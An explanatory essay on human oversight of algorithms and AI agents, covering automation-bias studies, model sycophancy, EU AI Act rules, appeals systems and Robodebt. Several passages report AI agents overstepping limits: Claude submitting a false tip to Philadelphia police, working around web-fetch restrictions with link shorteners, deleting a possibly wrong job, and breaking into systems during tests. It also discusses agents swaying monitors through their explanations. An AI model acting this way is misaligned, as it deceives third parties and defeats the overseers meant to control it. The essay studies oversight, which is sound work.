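Governments and hospitals used decision aids long before AI agents. These tools give a score or a suggested answer and leave the decision to a person. Early evidence on whether people can correct them was mixed.

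In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted less accurately than the score alone. They could not judge the accuracy of the score or of their own predictions. The scores pushed their estimates up for black defendants and down for white ones, so having a human in the process also made it less fair.

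*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, reports a more encouraging result from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible child abuse use a risk score to help decide which ones to investigate. A technical fault made the software show wrong scores for some families. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even in cases where ignoring a high score required a supervisor's approval.

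The difference in what the two groups knew helps reconcile these results. The online participants knew little about each defendant beyond what the algorithm had already used. The Allegheny staff had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had information that the fault had not affected.

Later experiments have shown how strong automation bias can be, even among professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong:

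| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the best group got most of these scans wrong. Training may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave diagnostic advice from a language model to 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI. Doctors who received only correct advice scored 85%, compared with 73% for those who received errors in half the cases.

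These experiments measure what happens when people accept bad advice. Overriding good advice is the opposite mistake, and counting overrides doesn't distinguish between the two. When a person overrides a machine on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right, so overrides improve accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of those cases.

Judges often fall short of that standard. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined pretrial release decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. These better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking recent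 events. The exact percentages depend on estimates of how detained defendants would have behaved if released, but only a large error in those estimates would change the finding that most of these judges overrode the algorithm badly.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments covering many kinds of task and similarly found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is awkward for oversight, because organisations usually adopt a system when they believe it is better than their staff.

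Even experts with useful information of their own can combine it badly with an AI's predictions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which patients' clinical histories improved professional radiologists' diagnoses, but AI predictions did not reliably do so. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had already seen in the scan. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would be best to send most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone.

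The telephone company can keep the override, but an overseer who uses it should have a reason that the agent could not have taken into account. If she has found payments under an old account number, she is in the position of the Allegheny staff. If she has only the agent's summary and a feeling that something is off, she resembles the online participants and would do better to look for more evidence before deciding. The company should also check a sample of each overseer's overrides against what later turned out to be true. About one overseer in ten may be very good at this, as among the judges, and the checks would help the company identify them.

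### Arguing with the model

The quickest way for an overseer to challenge an agent's mistake is to tell the agent about it, and this often works. But a language model's reply is an unreliable sign of whether the objection was right.

*SycEval* (Fanous and colleagues, 2025) put mathematical and medical questions to three leading models of the time and then argued against their answers. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases. They went from wrong to right in 44% of all cases and from right to wrong in 15% (figures are rounded). Much of this was useful correction, but a confident overseer who was mistaken could also persuade a model to abandon a correct answer.

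How an overseer objects matters too. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), Kim and Khashabi found that models were more likely to accept a counterargument when a user made it as a reply than when they judged both positions side by side. Detailed reasoning persuaded them more, even when its conclusion was wrong, and casual feedback could sway them more than formal criticism.

Models can also resist changing their answers. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had models answer a question, receive advice and then answer again. A model was less likely to change its first answer when it could see that answer than when the researchers hid it, which suggests that it favoured the answer partly because it was its own. Yet the models also gave opposing advice more weight than they should have. A model might therefore keep a wrong answer in one conversation and drop a correct one in the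 next. These experiments mostly used models from 2024 or early 2025, and current models may behave differently.

Suppose the overseer is right in 24% of her challenges, like the sincere colleague in the discussion of devil's advocates. The agent backs down 80% of the time when it is wrong and 40% of the time when it is right. When it backs down, the chance that she was right is

(0.24 × 0.8) / (0.24 × 0.8 + 0.76 × 0.4) = 39%

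If the AI gives way when she challenges it, that is some evidence that it was wrong, but in most such cases it was right the first time. If it doesn't give way, there is still about a 10% chance that it is wrong. Arguing longer won't settle the matter, so she needs to check the payment record or ask someone else to.

Anthropic took a similar view of persuasion when it designed its automated check. The check receives the user's instructions and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic worried that the agent could use them to lead the check to a bad decision. The check performed worse when Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier actions. Human overseers usually read the agent's explanation, often before anything else.

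Even a successful argument may save only this customer's account. The person who can change the cancellation rules doesn't see the conversation, and the company may have no record that anyone objected.

The agent may also find another way to do what the overseer tried to prevent. In October 2026 Anthropic reported several cases of this in tests and internal use of Claude models. Most were what the company calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. These limits were technical barriers, not a person's objections, but such cases are a good reason to enforce an important "no" through the agent's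 permissions as well as stating it in the conversation.

### Handing the case to someone senior

An overseer can refer a case to a senior colleague when she is unsure, lacks the authority to decide or thinks the problem extends beyond one decision. The colleague may be able to change the rules, but usually has less time and knows less about the case. If he receives only her summary of the agent's summary, he is in the same position as the Israeli reviewers who worked from finished assessments.

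Allegheny County investigated calls with the highest risk scores by default, and staff needed a supervisor's agreement to screen one out. This protects a child if a tired worker dismisses a serious report, but it also makes more work for staff who disagree with the score. Staff still overrode wrong scores, although nobody knows how many more they would have overridden without the extra step.

Software can also refer decisions to a person. If Anthropic's check blocks Claude three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, the agent stops and asks the user to decide. If no human is present, the program shuts down instead. This is annoying for someone who expected finished work in the morning, but much safer than letting the agent treat silence as permission.

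The most useful person to ask isn't always the most senior. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared computer system. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to somebody else. The user, unlike a director, could have settled the question in seconds. Similarly, the telephone company should send factual doubts about a payment to a billing clerk, and doubts about whether the agent should cancel accounts at all to a manager who has the authority to stop it.

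### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Nobody can escalate a case without knowing it exists. On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running in an automated test, making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the form for tips from the public, writing that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area. It then submitted the form.

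Nobody noticed for more than two months. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives enough dates to show where the time went:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

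Detection was the step that mainly failed, since noticing the problem took 72 of the 81 days that passed before the police knew. No overseer approved the submission, and evidently nobody was watching the run closely enough to interrupt it. The limits set in advance also had a gap. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

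Notifying the police took another nine days, which is short next to 72 but a long time to wait before telling a police force that one of its murder files may contain invented evidence. Some of that time presumably went on working out what had happened and telling senior staff. Anthropic hasn't published dates for those steps, so outsiders can't tell whether escalation was slow or whether the company knew enough to call the police several days earlier.

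The police didn't know about the tip either until Anthropic told them. Their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The spam filter prevented any harm to the investigation, but they haven't explained why it caught the message, so it may have been luck. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Finding such cases afterwards is a large task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a group of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident from January that the company found only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial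 filter picked out. Reviewing those at two minutes each would have taken one person about 38,000 working days. Only a machine can do the first reading at that scale, so people have to rely on it to select the transcripts they read.

Searches like these can find a false tip, but they can't withdraw it before someone reads it. To prevent that, the agent has to stop before it submits a form to the outside world. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and it has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension blocks a whole class of actions without relying on an overseer to notice a problem late at night.

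### What Article 14 requires

European law will soon require companies to make human intervention possible in the systems it considers most dangerous. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The amount of oversight should match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

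- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border work where it would be disproportionate. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

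These rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys. The telephone company's agent would probably not count as high-risk, since cancelling phone accounts isn't one of the listed uses.

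Other law may fill part of the gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies can already foresee that agents may exceed their instructions, because cases of this have been well publicised. On this account, a responsible director could not approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority. The argument relies mainly on general principles of negligence, which courts have not yet tested on many agents.

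Article 14 covers approving, interrupting and overriding fairly well, but it doesn't require anyone to show that overseers catch errors. A provider could formally comply by installing a stop button and warning staff about automation bias, even if the staff then approve 97% of what they see. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had been trained to use AI and still followed bad advice, which suggests that awareness alone does little to prevent this.

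### Whether required oversight makes bad systems acceptable

Ben Green, who ran the 2019 experiments with Chen, thinks such rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing and correcting a wrong score. He argues that relying on them to catch errors therefore creates a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person overseeing the system instead of those who chose it.

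Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives review the plan. Without that evidence, the agency shouldn't rely on oversight as a safeguard. He does not propose removing the person and leaving the algorithm in charge.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) makes a similar argument from Chinese history. Emperors kept the right to decide, but ministers and court officials held much of the real power because they controlled which documents reached the emperor and drafted the replies. An overseer who signs what an AI system has selected, summarised and drafted may be in the emperor's position. Niu also compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures where governments were more capable and more digital. Niu suspects that such governments hide or absorb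 failures more easily, but they may just have fewer of them.

The Allegheny study is the best empirical reply to Green. The staff there compensated for a fault that nobody had anticipated, and a system without them would have acted on the wrong scores. If people can provide this protection under the right conditions, it makes sense to find out what those conditions are. Johann Laux takes roughly this approach in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). Laux accepts that overseers are often unreliable and may have bad incentives, and proposes overseeing them too, borrowing from democratic institutions, which assume that people in power need others to check them.

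Anthropic would replace rules requiring particular forms of human involvement with a test of whether people can effectively monitor the AI and intervene. This avoids pointless approvals, but the test is too easy to meet on its own. In July 2026, Anthropic had the technical means to stop its model from writing to the Philadelphia police, but nobody used them.

Green's criticism is strongest when an organisation justifies deploying a doubtful system by pointing to human oversight but never measures how well that oversight works. The obvious remedy is to test real overseers as Anthropic did its paid testers, by planting a few wrong decisions that have no real consequences and counting how many they catch. If the telephone company planted 100 bad cancellations over a month and its overseer stopped 14, the company would know that her approval was not protecting customers. It could then give her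 fewer cases and better evidence, or stop letting the agent cancel accounts. The results shouldn't count towards her appraisal, because that would give her a reason to refuse any cancellation that looked odd, even when the account really was overdue.

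## Appeals against automated decisions

If the telephone company's overseer stops 14 of 100 bad cancellations, the other 86 customers lose their phone lines and have to bring any further challenge themselves. In an appeal, a human reviewer decides whether the system was wrong about one person, usually after the decision has taken effect. The customer may not know that he can appeal.

### From notice to remedy

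A customer needs to know what the company decided and why. A message that his account was closed "for non-payment" gives him little to dispute, but he can spot a mistake right away if the message also lists the bills and account number the AI agent checked.

Organisations sometimes refuse to give reasons. Idaho used a formula to set the budgets of people receiving care through Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, and claimed that the formula was a trade secret. According to Pi and colleagues, the people affected changed their argument to say that without the formula they had no meaningful opportunity to contest cuts to their budgets. In 2017 they won a court order to replace the system.

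The customer then has to be able to explain his case. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the European Commission has provisionally found that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram apparently can't add explanations or evidence. A reviewer who has only the information the system used will often reach the same conclusion. She also needs the power to reverse the decision, and she shouldn't be the person who approved it.

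If he wins the appeal, the company should reconnect the line, return his old number and refund any fees. It also has to decide whether to correct the agent. Abiri argues for remedies that fix both the outcome and the rule that produced it.

A wrongly treated person can drop out at any of these steps. Suppose 80% of customers whose accounts the company wrongly cancels learn that they can appeal, half of those understand the stated reason well enough to see the error, 40% of those file, and the reviewer recognises 70% of the errors that reach her. The company then corrects 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 11%, of its mistakes. A perfect reviewer would raise this only to 16%, while giving everyone a reason they could understand would raise it to 22%.

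### The rights that apply in 2026

European and British law give people several rights against automated decisions:

| Right | Decisions it covers | What the person can get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision | Some human involvement may take a decision outside the rule |
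| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Similar ones with no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, plus the same three safeguards | It permits many more such decisions |
| Article 86 of the EU's AI Act | Significant ones that use most kinds of listed high-risk system | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No right to a review |
| Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) | An online platform's decisions about posts and accounts | A free complaint to the platform | The platform reviews its own decision |
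| Article 21 of the DSA | The same | A review by a certified outside body | The platform doesn't have to comply |

The biggest difficulty with Article 22 is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If the telephone company's overseer clicks "approve" on every cancellation, the company can say that a human made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Approving cases by reflex should also fail the British test of meaningful involvement, but a customer would struggle to find out how long the overseer had spent on the case.

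In 2025 the same court ruled in the case of a woman in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month contract by a mobile phone company after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had actually used her data. A company that claims this information is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which decides how much to disclose.

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR bans solely automated decisions of this kind unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Since February 2026 the UK has allowed them on almost any lawful ground if the safeguards are in place, but it keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The European Commission also proposed loosening Article 22, which EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, called a shift away from "a prohibition with limited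 exceptions". EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states later dropped the change.

The British act also created a duty for organisations to handle complaints about their use of personal data, as CPD UK's *Complaint Handling Obligations in Data Protection Law* explains. A customer can complain if the company has mishandled his data, but the duty doesn't entitle him to a new decision about his account.

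Article 86 has the advantage of applying even when a human takes the final decision, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. The organisation using the system must give the explanation, not the company that built it. It is less clear when the right begins. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the EU's recent postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in another chapter, so it may formally have applied since 2 August 2026. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the rules that classify these systems as high-risk among those delayed until December 2027, and a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then. Either way, the right probably wouldn't help the telephone customer, since the company's agent is unlikely to count as high-risk.

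Under the Digital Services Act, people have at least six months to complain to the platform. Platforms must not decide these complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. As Verfassungsblog (2024) notes, this seems to allow staff to supervise the process without examining every complaint. A user's appeal against an automated decision could therefore also be decided automatically.

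### Medicare Advantage denials

The US has some of the best figures on appeals, though they aren't specific to decisions made by algorithms. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of the public health insurance for Americans who are over 65 or disabled. Its insurers require doctors to get approval before giving many kinds of care. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials, but 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

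KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a lower success rate for appeals, 67% in 2025. The newer figure covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers, so it doesn't show that appeals became less successful. The insurers also didn't have to publish how many appeals they received.

In June 2024, insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after leaving hospital. Patients and doctors appealed against 18% of those denials and won 95% of those appeals, according to *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general. Half the requests went through naviHealth, a contractor owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on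 appeal.

naviHealth also developed nH Predict, an algorithm at the centre of a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The families of two dead patients say the company used it in place of doctors' judgement to end care too early. Its subsidiary Optum says that nH Predict only supports care and that doctors decide what is medically necessary. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that a judge ordered UnitedHealth in March 2026 to hand over a wide range of documents, but the court has not yet decided who is right. The 97% can't settle the matter, because it covers all of naviHealth's denials of admission, and nobody has published how many of them involved the algorithm.

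In Medicare Advantage, a case automatically goes to an independent reviewer if the insurer rejects an appeal, and this feature seems worth copying. The inspector general has suggested that the automatic review encourages insurers to look harder at the first appeal. In 2025, insurers reversed 47% and 43% of appealed denials in two other US insurance programmes without automatic outside review, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage. The programmes differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

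### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The reversal rate of about 80% covers only denials that people appealed, and those people may have had much stronger cases than everyone else. The rate therefore doesn't show that insurers get that share of all denials wrong.

Suppose an organisation refuses 100 people, 10 of them appeal and 8 win. If the reviewer is always right, 8 of the appealed refusals were wrong and 2 were correct, but nobody knows about the other 90. The organisation could have been wrong in anywhere from 8% of the 100 refusals, if all 90 were correct, to 98%, if all 90 were wrong.

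In general, if a is the share of people who appeal and w is the share of appeals they win, the share wrongly refused lies between

a × w and 1 − a × (1 − w)

The gap between the two limits is 1 − a, the share of people who did not appeal. A higher success rate moves the range up but does not narrow it.

| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals won | Share wrongly denied, on this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
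| All Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Skilled nursing admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| UnitedHealth, as alleged in the lawsuit | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% to 99.98% |

The bottom row comes from the original 2023 complaint in the nH Predict case. The plaintiffs claimed that the algorithm had a 90% error rate because more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but they also said that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. Even if both figures are correct, the algorithm could be nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

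A successful appeal doesn't necessarily show that the first decision was unreasonable either. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the care. In that case, the insurer could have been right to refuse based on what it knew, even though the patient needed treatment. Reviewers also make mistakes, so even the wide ranges in the table understate the uncertainty.

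Reversal rates also vary by type of decision. The HHS inspector general's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found that insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals. An average across all services can therefore hide a serious problem with one of them. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* examines such differences, but insurers don't yet routinely report their decisions by type of service.

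The best way to estimate the error rate is to review some of the cases that nobody appealed. If the organisation in the example has refused many thousands of people at the same rates, it could pick 200 non-appealers at random. If it had wrongly refused 20 of them, it could estimate that about 9 in every 90 non-appealers were wrongly refused. Adding the 8 who won their appeals gives an error rate of about 17%, with a margin for sampling error of roughly 13% to 21%. The organisation would learn far more from this modest audit than from a large number of appeals. The audit could also include people whom the system treated too generously, who have no reason to complain.

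### Social media appeals in Europe

Social media users file far more appeals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users submitted 165 million appeals to platforms in two years and that platforms reversed 30% of the decisions appealed. The volume is probably largely because appealing takes a few taps and people care about their accounts. The totals don't separate decisions made by software from those made by human moderators.

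Far fewer people go to the outside bodies, which reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. That was about one dispute for every 23,000 internal appeals, if internal appeals came in evenly over the two years. The number of disputes has since grown quickly. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies, received more than 24,000 in the year to March 2026, and about half were eligible.

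Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) divides its 10,285 decisions into three groups:

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's decision overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Platform's decision upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |
| User won by default because the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 | 72% |

The reversal rate is 59% for cases the centre could review and 88% with defaults included. Neither figure measures how often users got their accounts or posts back, because the decisions aren't binding and the centre doesn't receive consistent information about whether platforms carry them out. People with suspended accounts did especially badly. More than 5,000 had eligible disputes, but the centre received enough material to decide fewer than 150 on their merits.

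Another outside body, User Rights, does track what platforms do after it makes a recommendation. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that TikTok handled almost 90% of disputed content in line with the body's recommendation, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Two of the five authors work for User Rights, which has an interest in more compliance, but the separate figures show a difference between platforms that an average would have hidden. TikTok's figure should also be credited partly to a procedure in which User Rights first sends the user's explanation to the platform, so that it can correct an obvious mistake without waiting for a ruling. This settled 36% of completed cases across all platforms.

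The law also lets people appeal a platform's decision not to act. For example, someone who reports a threatening post can appeal if the platform leaves it up. Of the decisions it reviewed, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 63% of those that left reported content up and 52% of removals. If only people whose posts were removed could appeal, a platform could improve its record by removing less, regardless of the harm to people receiving threats.

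### What Meta's Oversight Board decides

From October 2020 to the end of 2021, users sent Meta's Oversight Board more than a million appeals. It published 20 decisions and overturned Meta in 14. The board issued more than 50 decisions in 2023, but nearly everyone who appeals still gets no ruling. It picks cases that raise wider problems, so its reversal rate is almost useless for judging how accurate Meta's moderation is.

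The board's influence depends on what it does with those few cases. In 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer because it showed nipples, although the rules allowed this for health campaigns. After the board took up the case, Meta restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The board went ahead anyway and told Meta to improve how its software recognised text on such images. By the board's account, in one month of 2023 the improved software sent human reviewers about 2,500 posts that it would previously have removed.

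Meta must obey the board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject recommendations about its rules or software. In January 2025 Meta announced major changes to its moderation policies, and the board later criticised the company for making them hastily. Such a board can correct a faulty filter more easily than it can change the company's direction.

The board's minority opinions show what its members disagreed about. In 2021, for example, the board upheld Facebook's removal of a Dutch video showing adults in blackface as the character Zwarte Piet. The majority thought there was enough evidence of harm to justify the removal, while a minority thought the evidence did not connect this post to that harm. But because the opinions are unsigned, outsiders can't check whether the same few members are repeatedly outvoted.

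### Whether an appeal feels fair

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several designs for appealing automated decisions to suspend social media accounts. In a large online experiment, they asked people how fair, accountable and trustworthy the process seemed and how much control they felt they had. None of the designs did better than offering no appeal.

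Participants' written appeals may help explain why. They disputed the decision itself, as well as the platform's right to police content, its use of automation and its inconsistency. A form for reconsidering one suspension couldn't address the broader complaints. The experiment measured perceptions, so an appeal that left people just as unhappy could still have corrected errors.

Later studies have been more encouraging. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues had people choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a quick answer and a chance to take part in the review, which they thought would help the reviewer understand their situation. They also valued being treated with dignity.

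Mireia Yurrita and colleagues gave 267 people a loan scenario in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed, but the researchers found no such effect from human oversight. This fits better with the 2022 result than it first appears, because a person who supervises a system in the background differs from one who listens to your side. Both studies used hypothetical decisions, and someone who has actually been denied a loan might care much more about the outcome.

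An appeal can also seem fair to the customer and still reach the wrong answer. If a friendly reviewer listens patiently but confirms a wrong decision, the customer may be satisfied even though they still have no phone. The company should therefore measure what appellants think of the process separately from whether it reaches the right answer.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how people can win appeals against an automated system while it remains in use. From 2016 to 2019, the government used automated calculations to claim that hundreds of thousands of people had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's fortnightly income, but tax office records usually showed annual income. The system divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

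This caused serious errors for people with irregular work. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her A$13,000 income averages A$500 over 26 fortnights. The system would treat her as having earned A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had truthfully reported no income, and could demand that she repay benefits because of A$6,500 she never earned while claiming them. To avoid this, she would have to produce payslips or bank records that might be several years old.

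In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that the averaged figures could not prove a debt. He also held that the department had to prove the debt and could not require the person to disprove it. He reached the same conclusion in other cases that year. The department neither appealed his rulings nor stopped using the method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so others with the same kind of debt could not easily learn that someone had already won.

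The department had little reason to appeal. Dropping one debt cost it a few thousand dollars, whereas losing at a higher level could have produced a published ruling against the whole scheme. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government withdrew the debt and argued that there was nothing left to decide, much as Meta had over the breast cancer post. In a second case, it conceded in November 2019 that Deanna Amato's debt was unlawful. In a later class action, the court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

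In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might be unlawful. The commission also criticised the departments' failure to act on the tribunal's decisions. It recommended a system for identifying rulings that raise wider legal or policy questions and bringing them to senior officials. It also recommended that the tribunal publish significant first-level decisions.

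These recommendations address the right problem. Carney was independent, understood the law and had the power to cancel a debt, so more independence or training would not have helped. He had no way to make the department apply his reasoning to the next person.

### From one successful appeal to a better system

Robodebt was not unusual in this respect. Pi and colleagues found that organisations sometimes granted exceptions to people who sued but resisted wider changes. Arkansas, for example, used an algorithm to allocate hours of home care, and nearly half the recipients had their support cut. The state granted exceptions to those who sued, but abandoned the algorithm only after lawsuits and public outcry.

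Even a ruling against the whole system may not be enough. People in Idaho won a court order in 2017 to replace the Medicaid formula, but the state had still not fully complied when Pi and colleagues wrote their study, fourteen years after the dispute began. By contrast, the British government withdrew an algorithm for grading school-leavers within days of releasing its results in August 2020. The harm was obvious, had a clear source and affected students across the country at the same time. The government could also use the grades that teachers had already estimated for their students.

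An organisation can correct a system more easily if it has a temporary substitute for it. After a few customers won appeals about changed account numbers, the telephone company could send every account with a changed number to a billing clerk until someone fixed the fault, without having to shut down its agent. It could also check the earlier cancellations for customers who had never appealed.

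## A challenge channel for AI agents, worked through with numbers

Suppose the telephone company now uses several AI agents to pay suppliers, issue refunds and close accounts. Together they take 20,000 consequential actions a week, and the company wants one channel for people to challenge any of these actions. Each week, 100 of the actions are wrong in a way that a person could see from the record. All the figures for this company, including its costs and deadlines, are illustrative, and a real company would have to measure its own.

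There are few published examples of a challenge channel for AI agents to copy. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, most of them research papers. Forty clearly showed how the agent used its tools, and 37 showed what record it left. Only two clearly showed how to recover from a wrong action, and only one showed how to contest it. Companies may have channels they don't describe in public, but the researchers deliberately chose detailed documents.

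### From 100 errors to 12 corrections

The channel corrects an error only if an overseer notices it, files a challenge and persuades a reviewer. Suppose overseers notice 30% of errors and file on half of those, and reviewers uphold 80% of valid challenges. The number of errors corrected each week is then

100 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 12

Of the other 88 errors, overseers miss 70, notice but don't challenge 15, and lose 3 on review. The table shows what happens if the company improves one step and leaves the others alone:

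| Step | Starting rate | Better rate | Errors corrected at the better rate | Errors corrected at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 30% | 60% | 24 | 40 |
| Filing | 50% | 80% | 19 | 24 |
| Upholding | 80% | 95% | 14 | 15 |

Noticing has the most room to improve because it starts lowest, but doing so is expensive. Reading all 20,000 records at two minutes each would take 667 hours a week, or about 17 full-time staff. Getting people to file challenges more often might take only a simpler form and a manager who doesn't mind them, so I expect most companies to get more for their money from that at first.

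The 30% is close to a result in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults were hidden, meaning the code still passed the visible tests. People fixed 27.8% of these in the first round. They then saw how their first three solutions had done, and in the second round they fixed 51.4%. The feedback may not explain the whole gain, because they had also had more practice by then. If the telephone company's overseers improved as much, the channel would correct about 20 errors a week. But even 30% may be optimistic, because the participants looked at every piece of work, while overseers will never open most of the 20,000 records.

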